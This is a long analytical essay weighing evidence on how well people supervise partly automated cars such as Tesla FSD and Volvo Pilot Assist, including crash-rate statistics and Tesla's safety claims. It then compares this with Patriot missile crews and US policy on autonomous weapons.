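Researchers from IIHS and MIT followed volunteers for a month in a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that, after a month with Pilot Assist, the first ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures from a second analysis, which the researchers did after finding errors in how they had coded the video. The 17-fold rise is hard to interpret without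 the starting frequency, because it could mean a change from 0.1% of the time to 1.7%, or from 1% to 17%.

The same drivers were less likely to be disengaged with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually. This fits Kaber and Endsley's advice to leave people part of the work, since a driver using only cruise control still has to steer. But once the drivers knew both systems, only four of the ten ever used cruise control by itself, and those four did so rarely, so drivers may not choose the arrangement that keeps them most alert.

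*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 29 people in three groups. In the first two groups, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted from the start, and spent more than 30% of the time distracted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). That group had the latest software, with updated attention reminders, but the researchers had also recruited it differently, choosing people who drove a lot on motorways. We therefore can't tell whether the software, the people or the roads made the difference.

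A companion study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. This appears to be the research Homendy cited on how drivers learn a sequence of warnings. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders to hold the wheel rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers were letting go more often but had become better at responding before the warnings escalated. About half of the reminders were false alarms, given when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Sixteen warnings ended with the driver locked out of Autopilot, and one driver was responsible for 12 of those. If owners vary as much, a small minority may account for much of the risk.

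In *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, however, the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, used a reaction task which suggested that drivers initially paid more attention to their surroundings with Level 2 automation than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention under automation had dropped significantly on the simpler motorway. They also did more unrelated tasks and received more warnings. The reaction task measures mental workload, and a high workload could mean that drivers were watching carefully or that they found an unfamiliar system tiring to supervise. Either way, an experiment that tests people on their first day with a system may miss problems that develop with use.

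Tesla has data on far more driving. Its *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting its application to offer FSD in Europe, counts 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America in two months of 2025. In 2.5% of them, the car had warned the driver about attention or hands in the previous seven seconds. Tesla calls such distraction rare, but 2.5% is about 13 million lane changes. More importantly, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the driver was paying attention, as the San Antonio crash showed.

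### Owners of cars that share the steering

NHTSA had criticised Autopilot for switching off its steering when the driver tried to help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation, done to find out whether such designs affect drivers. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car.

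Respondents watched videos from the driver's viewpoint. In one, the car was about to overtake a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in another the pickup and trailer were weaving. Owners of systems that share the steering were 40% less likely than owners of the other systems to say they would leave the wheel alone in the first case, and 48% less likely in the second. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer towards one side of the lane.

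Each pair of brands includes one system that allows hands-free driving and one that does not, so the difference is less likely to come from hands-free driving itself. But with only two brands on each side, any other difference between the cars or their buyers could produce the result. The owners were not randomly assigned their cars, and cautious people may prefer certain brands. The respondents were also sitting at a computer when they said what they would do.

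Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers avoid steering if they have to switch the system back on afterwards. That is plausible, but most owners believed that their system shared the steering, including many whose system did not, and those owners can hardly have been consciously avoiding a nuisance they did not know about. Mueller suggests that the influence may be implicit, but confirming this would require observing drivers on the road. The survey did find that many Tesla and General Motors owners misunderstood what their cars do when the driver steers, which can cause mode confusion.

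### Drivers who appear to be asleep

NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal. Unless all the videos were staged, some drivers sleep while the car drives, and the car's safeguards do not always stop them promptly.

The videos can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people film and post what is startling, and most sleeping drivers presumably go unnoticed. The number of videos also can't be compared with the number for other cars. A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car usually leaves the lane within seconds, before anyone can film it, whereas a Tesla may keep driving long enough for a passing motorist to do so. The automation may encourage some people to sleep, but it also prevents some of them from dying in a crash.

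Drivers seem to be less drowsy with FSD, according to Tesla's own figures. On North American motorways, its cabin cameras detected 701 fatigue events in 1.6 million miles with FSD and 2,744 in 2.1 million miles of manual driving, so the rate with FSD was one-third of the manual rate. But Tesla did not adjust for the time of day, and if people drive manually more often at night, that alone could produce much of the gap. The cameras also cannot detect fatigue in drivers who cover them.

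### Crash rates of equipped cars

A partly automated car may prevent more crashes than its driver's inattention causes, so more distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes. One way to find out is to compare crash rates for cars of the same model with and without the system.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, compared insurance claims for cars with and without driver-assistance systems. Its data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States (IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. On BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, the warnings and braking cut such claims by 13%, and cars that also had adaptive cruise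 control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system brought no detectable further reduction.

Most insurance claims come from minor collisions at low speed, where drivers seldom use these systems, so total claims could easily hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore looked at police reports from 17 states on crashes of the same models between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on motorways, and divided the counts by the miles the cars had travelled. She also found that BMW had fitted a better emergency brake to cars with adaptive cruise control. That brake may have caused the extra reduction in BMW claims, so she left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her analysis.

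As a check, she repeated the comparison on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the automation. The table gives crash rates for cars with the Level 2 system, compared with cars with only the corresponding safety feature (emergency braking or lane-departure prevention).

| Cars and crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
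| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower, not significant | No significant difference |

Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes on motorways, but their advantage did not shrink on roads where drivers hardly used the system (last column). Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains at least part of the difference. Cicchino suspected the headlights, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have better ones and the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. But other IIHS research found that good headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, while Rogues with the system had 43% fewer lane departures on dark motorways, so headlights are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

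The check has its own weakness, which Cicchino partly acknowledges, because she knew how far each group of cars had travelled but not on which roads. People may buy ProPILOT Assist because they drive a lot on motorways. A smaller share of their miles would then be on slow roads, so they would have fewer slow-road crashes per total mile driven, whatever the system did. Their extra motorway driving would also make the system look less effective on motorways than it was.

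A bigger limitation is that Cicchino did not know whether the system was on in any of the crashes. In one trial she cites, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If BMW drivers used their system for 15% of their miles, halving the crash rate while it was on would reduce total crashes by 7.5%, and doubling the rate would increase them by 15%. The BMW result is compatible with anything from a 32% fall to a 17% rise, so it cannot show whether the system halves the risk or doubles it.

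Nobody has demonstrated that partial automation makes driving safer, but the data are also too weak to show that it makes no difference. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", which reasonably avoids claiming a safety benefit but suggests that it has no effect on safety. The evidence for emergency braking, which requires no supervision, is much stronger. Rogues with emergency braking but no Level 2 system were in about half as many motorway rear-end crashes as Rogues without emergency braking.

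There is little evidence on newer systems. Cicchino cites a 2022 study of General Motors' Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without it. She also cites a 2023 study in which Cadillacs braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than under manual control in similar conditions. Braking hard less often may mean that the car avoided dangerous situations, but a driver who fails to notice a hazard doesn't brake hard either, so this measure could make an inattentive driver look safe.

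### Tesla's case for supervised driving

Unlike the researchers who rely on police and insurance records, Tesla knows when its system was on. Its safety page reports one major collision for every 5.3 million miles with FSD, against one for every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek, which would make FSD about eight times as safe. Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or a similar device. The FSD figure is based on 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

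Tesla makes a better argument when it compares FSD with Teslas that people drive by hand. It calls this the most direct comparison because both groups report through the same equipment. The European application gives the rates for North America from January to October 2025, and counts manual driving only in cars that have emergency braking and Tesla's other active safety features.

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
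|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Busy local roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Minor local roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

The overall rate of serious crashes was 61% lower with FSD than with manual driving, but this exaggerates the benefit because 63% of the FSD miles were on motorways, the safest roads, compared with 46% of the manual miles. If the FSD miles had been spread across the four types of road in the same proportions as the manual miles, the rate would have been about 48% lower. That would still be a remarkable reduction for a system that is said to make the drivers supervising it worse.

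The figures also allow a rough test of the theory that a better machine can cause more harm because its supervisors stop watching. On busy local roads, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 43% from 2024 to 2025, after a major software update. Drivers there may have become less attentive, but evidently not by enough to outweigh the improvement in the software. On motorways the rate rose by 17%, but there were only 29 such collisions in 2024, so the true change could have been anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise.

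Some of Tesla's other evidence is weaker. The company reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. At the rate of major and minor collisions in Teslas driven by hand in North America, the chance of driving that far without a collision would be about one in five.

The *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road-safety group, says that EU governments may vote on 15 December on whether to approve Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which is a better description of a Level 2 system.

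### Why "ten times safer" was wrong

For much of 2025, Tesla's leaders said that driving with FSD was ten times safer than ordinary driving. A Reuters investigation, republished as MEXC's *Behind the curtain* (2026), found that the company counted its own crashes only when an airbag or similar device went off, but counted everyone else's whenever a vehicle was towed away. The second count therefore included many crashes too mild to set off an airbag.

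Marco Benedetti, a statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national average. Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three. Tesla later excluded Autopilot's miles, which are mostly on motorways, and reduced its claim to about seven times, but it still used tow-away crashes for the national average.

Tesla says it used tow-away crashes because they are the closest match in the federal statistics to its own major collisions. But the federal data it used also recorded airbag deployments, so a closer match was available. Tesla also points out, fairly, that many crashes never reach the police, which would make average drivers look safer than they are.

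Even a factor of three overstates the effect of FSD, because Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles 12.8, and newer cars of nearly every make have better safety equipment. Tesla's figures for its own early cars, which lack that equipment, suggest how much this could matter. When driven by hand, they had about three times as many major collisions per motorway mile as newer Teslas also driven by hand.

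The company nevertheless used its national comparison to persuade regulators. A Tesla manager told Swedish officials that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. Reuters found that this estimate depended on replacing every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla using FSD.

### How much of the halving is real

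The comparison among Teslas avoids the worst of these problems, but several remain. Tesla concedes that it did not control for weather, traffic, lighting or the difficulty of the situation, and describes its results as associations, not proof of cause. Drivers also decide when to switch FSD on. In the AAA Foundation's study, people used automation less when the driving was more demanding. If Tesla owners do the same, the hardest miles are counted as manual driving.

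The drivers and the cars also differ. FSD costs extra, and its buyers may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners. All the FSD cars in the table had a recent version of Tesla's computer and cameras, while the manual group included cars with older hardware.

Tesla tried to deal with this in a separate analysis of lane changes, restricted to cars with the recent hardware whose owners had enabled FSD. On motorways it found eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% lower rate with FSD. Better driving alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. FSD can wait for a convenient gap, while people also change lanes in a hurry to avoid an obstacle or catch an exit, and those hurried changes are the most likely to end in a crash.

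Another objection concerns how Tesla counts crashes that follow a handover. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the shorter period leaves out crashes to which FSD may have contributed, because a surprised driver can take longer than five seconds to respond. If FSD steers into a difficult position and the driver takes control seven seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. However, a 30-second window would include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing the results for both windows.

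Missing reports are a more serious problem for the national comparison than for this one. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. In its European application, Tesla also counts less violent impacts, and reports 48% to 59% fewer of these with FSD. But Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged. Data can also be lost this way when a person is driving, so the gaps would bias this comparison only if FSD crashes were more likely to go unreported. That might be the case if inattentive supervisors hit things at full speed, as the drivers in Williston and Mountain View did.

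Tesla's more detailed figures are decent evidence against a large increase in major collisions where people choose to use FSD. To explain the whole 48% difference, manual miles would have to be about 1.9 times as dangerous as FSD miles on the same types of road, for reasons unrelated to FSD. Bad weather, difficult junctions and different drivers could together account for that. If FSD doubled the risk, those other reasons would have to make manual miles nearly four times as dangerous, which is much harder to believe. The size of any benefit remains uncertain because the figures are poor evidence of it, and they do not count deaths separately. Koopman concludes that nothing useful can be learned from Tesla's figures, and that FSD may or may not turn out to be more dangerous than manual driving. That seems too harsh a verdict on the more detailed figures, but he was writing in November 2025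 about a report that separated only motorways from other roads.

Outsiders cannot check the numbers. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that the agency does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked it to collect the mileage, along with the type of road and the severity of each crash. They also objected that Tesla, alone among manufacturers, routinely redacts the details of its crash reports.

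### Waymo's driverless cars

Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Reuters describes Waymo's method as more rigorous than Tesla's. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, and publishes its results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

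The difference between Waymo's 82% and Tesla's 48% doesn't show that removing the driver makes a car safer. Waymo counts injuries, whereas Tesla counts airbag deployments. Waymo's comparison is with human drivers in general, and Tesla's is with people driving modern Teslas, who already have fewer crashes. The roads differ too, because Waymo carries passengers within selected cities, while most FSD miles are on motorways. Most importantly, Waymo designed its cars to drive without supervision on roads that it had mapped in advance, so their record doesn't show what would happen if Tesla or Ford owners stopped supervising their cars.

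Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are a closer comparison, since they run with nobody in the driver's seat. Electrek counts 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, about four times the human rate in similar conditions. This suggests that the drivers who supervise FSD are still useful. But 14 crashes is a small sample, and some were minor. Fortune (2026) mentions one at 2 mph, although Tesla later reported that a person had gone to hospital. Some of the cars carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat, so they were not entirely unsupervised.

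### Which charges the data can test

These data support the claim that driver and car together do worse than promised. Tesla promised a tenfold improvement, but a fairer count of the same kind of crash reduced it to threefold, even before adjusting for the age of the cars. Carmakers also promise that the driver will be paying attention, but volunteers in the Volvo studies were more distracted with the automation than without it.

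None of these data can show whether a Level 2 car would be safer without its supervisor, although the record of Tesla's robotaxis is weak evidence that it would not be.

The remaining charge is that supervised automation is worse than manual driving, and it is the one large datasets are best suited to test. So far, neither the insurance claims, nor Cicchino's crash rates, nor Tesla's figures show that these systems raise the overall crash rate. But the insurance claims and Cicchino's data could have missed quite a large effect, and Tesla is reporting on its own product.

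An experiment could provide a much better answer. Tesla could give FSD to a random half of a group of owners who do not have it, then count every major collision in both halves, whether or not the system was on. It would no longer matter who buys FSD, which miles they use it for or how many seconds before a crash they switch it off. If the owners used it for a fifth of their miles and it halved major collisions on those miles, their total would fall by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, Tesla would need about 1,400 collisions in each half, or roughly 230,000 cars driving 12,000 miles each for a year. Tesla says it has more than three million cars in the United States.

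## How far evidence from cars applies to weapons

Tesla could run a randomised trial of its software, but an army cannot randomise which crews face missile attacks. Real attacks are also too rare and too varied to provide a figure comparable to a crash rate. Anyone judging how well people supervise automatic weapons therefore has to use evidence from other fields. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* compares the Patriot shoot-downs with the Williston crash and the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner, and argues that in all of them people could not switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it. That explanation fits Williston well but the Tornado shoot-down poorly, because the Patriot crew acted quickly and went wrong by believing the computer.

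### The two jobs side by side

| Feature | Driver of a Level 2 car | Crew of an automatic air-defence weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Training and selection | A driving licence, and usually no training in supervision | A military course; commanders can select and remove people |
| Length of watch | One journey, which the driver can interrupt | Shifts that others set, sometimes for weeks with no real target |
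| Time budget | Usually seconds | From less than ten seconds to a few minutes |
| Machine's errors | Rare in any hour of driving | Rare for any one aircraft, but numerous when the sky is full |
| Independent evidence | The road itself | Friendly aircraft's radio signals and reports from other units |
| Feedback after an error | Usually immediate | Late, or none |
| Opponent | None | An enemy who may hide, jam or deceive |

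Unlike a carmaker, the Army can choose, test and rotate its operators, and put several on the same watch. NORAD operators' performance declined only on the midnight shift, which is some evidence that such people lapse less than drivers do. But being a professional doesn't alone guarantee good supervision. Uber's operator in Tempe had three weeks' training, and the Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the machine.

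Probably the most important difference is what the supervisor can see. A driver who looks up sees the road directly, however the car's software has interpreted it. A Patriot crew who look harder at the screen mostly see more output from the same radar and computer. They can seek evidence from elsewhere, such as an IFF reply or a voice on the radio, but the crew that shot down the Tornado got no reply and had poor communications. Many remedies for inattentive driving, such as cameras that check where the driver is looking, would therefore do little for a missile crew, because all three soldiers could be watching the screen and still be misled by a false track.

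The time budgets of drivers and weapons crews are hard to compare in seconds. Five seconds is often enough for an alert driver to deal with a stopped lorry, because the driver can see what it is. A crew with a minute may spend all of it trying to find out whose aircraft is on the screen. Takeover times from driving simulators largely reflect how quickly people look up and reach the controls, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to identify an aircraft.

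Drivers also learn faster from the machine's mistakes than weapon crews do. A driver whose car drifts towards a barrier notices the near miss and may remember the place, as the man in Mountain View did. If a Patriot crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the aircraft's symbol disappears from the screen, much as a destroyed missile's would. Until someone tells the crew what they hit, they may count the mistake as a success and trust the machine more.

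Quiet periods prepare missile crews poorly, just as they do drivers. But a car usually fails on the sort of road its driver has supervised it on many times, whereas a crew may train for years and then face real missiles, jamming and many allied aircraft in the same week.

A weapon's error rate may be far higher against an enemy who sends decoys or hides an attack among returning aircraft than in peacetime tests. An enemy can also exploit whatever rule the supervisors follow. If crews hold fire at anything that flies slowly, the enemy has more reason to use slow missiles. But enemy deception explains neither of the fatal Patriot shoot-downs in 2003, when all the confusion came from the American and British side.

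Figures from cars, such as how long Tesla owners look away, should therefore not be applied to a missile battery. The psychological mechanisms apply better, since the drivers in Victor's study who hit an obstacle they were watching and the crew that fired at the Tornado both seem to have expected the machine to be right. Missile crews probably look away less often than the evidence from roads suggests, but accept a wrong answer while paying full attention more often.

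### Acting and holding fire

A Level 2 driver usually has to do something the car hasn't done, such as brake for a parked fire engine, whereas the supervisor of an automatic weapon has to cancel something the machine is about to do. Cancelling is physically easy, and the supervisor doesn't have to steady a vehicle afterwards, so the rough braking and missed shoulder checks in takeover experiments have no real counterpart in weapon supervision.

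The hard part for an air-defence crew is deciding whether to fire. A driver who brakes unnecessarily may cause a rear-end collision, but usually loses only a few seconds. Holding fire does as little harm if the track is false, but it may be the worst thing the crew could do if a real missile is coming.

The Tornado was a false track because it was an aircraft mistaken for a missile. Holding fire would have harmed no one, and firing killed two men. The frigate USS Stark faced a real threat in May 1987. Iraqi jets hunting tankers were a familiar sight in the Persian Gulf, Iraq was not at war with the United States, and the ship's officers did not treat the approaching jet as hostile. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, was on standby. Even in automatic mode, it might not have saved the 37 sailors who died, because the ship's superstructure blocked its view of the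 incoming missiles.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the right decision depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the track is a real threat, R the deaths to expect if a real threat gets through, and F the deaths if the weapon hits a friendly or civilian aircraft. Holding fire then costs pR lives on average, and firing costs (1 − p)F, if every shot hits its target. Firing costs fewer lives when:

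p > F / (F + R)

| Deaths if the crew fires at a false track | Deaths if the crew ignores a true one | Probability needed to justify firing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as in the Tornado | 3, the soldiers in a Patriot cabin | 40% |
| 290, as in the Iran Air Airbus | 37, as on the Stark | 89% |
| 2, in a fighter | 28, as when a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in 1991 | 7% |

The last row weakens the case against the Patriot crews. If the computer in Iraq had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, slightly more than half of the missile symbols would have represented real missiles. A crew protecting a barracks would then have been right to fire at a symbol it had not examined, if its only alternative had been not to fire.

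An air-defence crew seldom has to choose immediately between firing and holding fire. A few seconds spent checking a track's speed can greatly raise or lower the probability that it is hostile, and the check is worth making as long as the crew can still intercept the target afterwards. Alpha's officers made such a check in 2003, and a pilot survived. A driver who has seen a stopped lorry gains nothing by waiting, so advising supervisors to "act early" is sensible on the road. The same advice could lead a missile crew to fire before checking and kill someone.

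Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, would instead change what is at stake. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, he recommends "tactical patience", in which an unmanned system accepts the risk of destruction and moves closer to find out whether a threat is real. If only the machine is in danger, R in the formula falls to zero, so the machine should not fire until it is certain of the threat. The idea is attractive for a drone but helps much less with a Patriot battery, which has soldiers in its cabin and often a base or a city behind it.

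The Army now sets the default mode of engagement by type of target. According to a manual cited by Brookings, Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This broadly matches the stakes, but the rule works only if the computer has classified the target correctly. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and under this manual crews would typically engage an aircraft misclassified that way automatically.

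### Remove the supervisor, rely on one or prepare one

Google decided that people could not be relied on to supervise its cars and set out to build cars that needed no human supervisor. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has made a related argument about weapons. In a 2019 article, she proposed replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification". She argues that people under time pressure often make poor decisions about targets, so having a person at the controls gives little assurance that a weapon is safe. She would rather require weapons to pass tests before anyone uses them. Her argument supports full automation only for weapons that can pass, and it does not support rushing to automate.

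The strongest objection is that no test resembles the war in which the weapon will be used. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, warned that real battlefields will always be more varied than the data used to build and check such systems. Testing how often a weapon misidentifies aircraft is feasible. Testers would need to watch it handle about 123,000 flights without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it would misidentify no more than one in 41,000. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the first month over Iraq. Peacetime air traffic could supply the flights for the test, but it would not include an enemy trying to cause a mistake.

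Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, gives a different reason to have a person approve each shot. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that a flawed autonomous weapon can repeat its error many times before anybody regains control, whereas a person approving each shot can stop after the first. Echo's case in 2003 supports his argument, because its screen showed 15 false missiles at once and a battery free to fire automatically might have launched at several of them.

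But a person can approve a shot without judging it. Lewis's 2019 report for CNA, as quoted by Brookings, found that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". According to Hawley, the battery fired by itself once its launchers were ready. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone approved the shot, but in neither did a person properly examine the target. Scharre recognises this danger, and told Breaking Defense that if the person is complacent or inattentive, "You have the illusion of human judgment." In a mass missile attack, even a diligent crew would not have time to judge each target.

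Others would keep the supervisor but redesign the job. Hawley wants crews with far more expertise, because they must understand a complex system to know when it is wrong. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran Sikorsky's automated helicopter project, rejected automation that is either on or off. His computer would monitor the pilot throughout the flight, and in a crisis would hand tasks back only when the pilot was ready for them. Matt Johnson, a former Navy pilot who became an AI researcher, similarly argued for an "interdependent system" rather than an independent one.

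Cherepinsky's design relies on the machine to keep working while the person gets ready. On Air France Flight 447, the airspeed sensors iced over, and the autopilot disengaged because it no longer had the data it needed. The surprised crew never worked out what had happened. One pilot kept pulling back on the stick, the aircraft stalled, and 228 people died. To keep flying until the pilots were ready, the computer would have needed a way to fly without reliable airspeed. Cherepinsky said that designers who don't know how to solve a problem "just hand the control back to the human being", even a human with no chance of succeeding.

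The objection to Hawley's answer is that an army may not carry it out. Good training is expensive, its benefits don't show until something goes wrong, and the Army largely ignored his team's method even after three deaths. An army that cannot keep experienced operators in their jobs should not buy a weapon that only experienced operators can use safely.

Approval for each shot makes most sense when there is time to check a target against independent evidence, and certification matters most when there isn't. Both cases require training, because somebody has to recognise which situation the crew is in and choose the mode.

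### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest person is held responsible despite having had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation survives. Her examples included the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the pilots' errors.

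The Tempe operator fits the theory's account of blame. Prosecutors charged her and not Uber, and the NTSB listed her inattention first in its probable cause. Yet Uber had decided that the car would give her no useful warning, that its built-in emergency brake would be off and that nobody would sit beside her. But Elish's idea also requires that the person blamed had limited control. The operator could have looked at the road, and an attentive person would at least have had a good chance of making the collision less severe. She was a crumple zone for Uber's design decisions, but she was also partly responsible for the crash through her own decisions.

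The Patriot tactical director had much less control than the operator. The director had seconds to act, three crews agreed that the missile was real, and an order to prepare apparently caused the battery to fire. On Elish's theory, the director should have been an ideal person to blame. The Army's board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. So the operator was punished and the director was not, although the director's situation fits the theory better.

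Two cases are too few to show how common the pattern is, but they show that blame does not automatically fall on the nearest human. The Army had an obvious reason to be lenient, since punishing someone for following its training would have drawn attention to the training. Civil courts can also divide the blame, as in *Benavides*, where the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla even though the driver had been reaching for his phone.

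Elish's idea is most useful before an accident, when a designer can ask what the supervisor could do with the information and time available. If the supervisor could do almost nothing, naming that person as the safeguard will provide someone to blame but add little safety.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

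The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the department's official summary. Those who authorise or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive's text adds that trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see what state the system is in. The combination of automatic mode and standby launchers that misled the tactical director in 2003 would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement.

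Having a person present is neither necessary nor enough to satisfy the directive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Somebody must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. By contrast, a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service's reading fits the text better, because the directive expressly covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention.

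On that reading, a commander who studies the threat and puts a Patriot battery in automatic mode may already have exercised the required judgement, even if nobody in the cabin could stop a mistaken shot. But that judgement can go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes before the launch. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers a search for the individual tanks. The equivalent for Patriot would be a battery put in automatic mode when missiles were expected and left in it when the sky filled with friendly aircraft.

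Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clarify such points. American diplomats had said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. They had a point, since the certainty needed to justify firing can vary widely. But the standard sets no minimum time to decide and no minimum catch rate, so it gives a commander little help in working out whether a crew with eight seconds is actually supervising the weapon.

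The same Pentagon official said that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is reasonable if those people have real control. Without it, the rule would make them the crumple zone that Elish describes.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed more specific rules in June as part of a draft defence bill. The rules would require a means of stopping the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected its targets. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually show how many of a weapon's mistakes its crew catches, a figure missing from every account of Patriot in 2003. The Pentagon's testing office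 would have to check that the weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon has this year proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.
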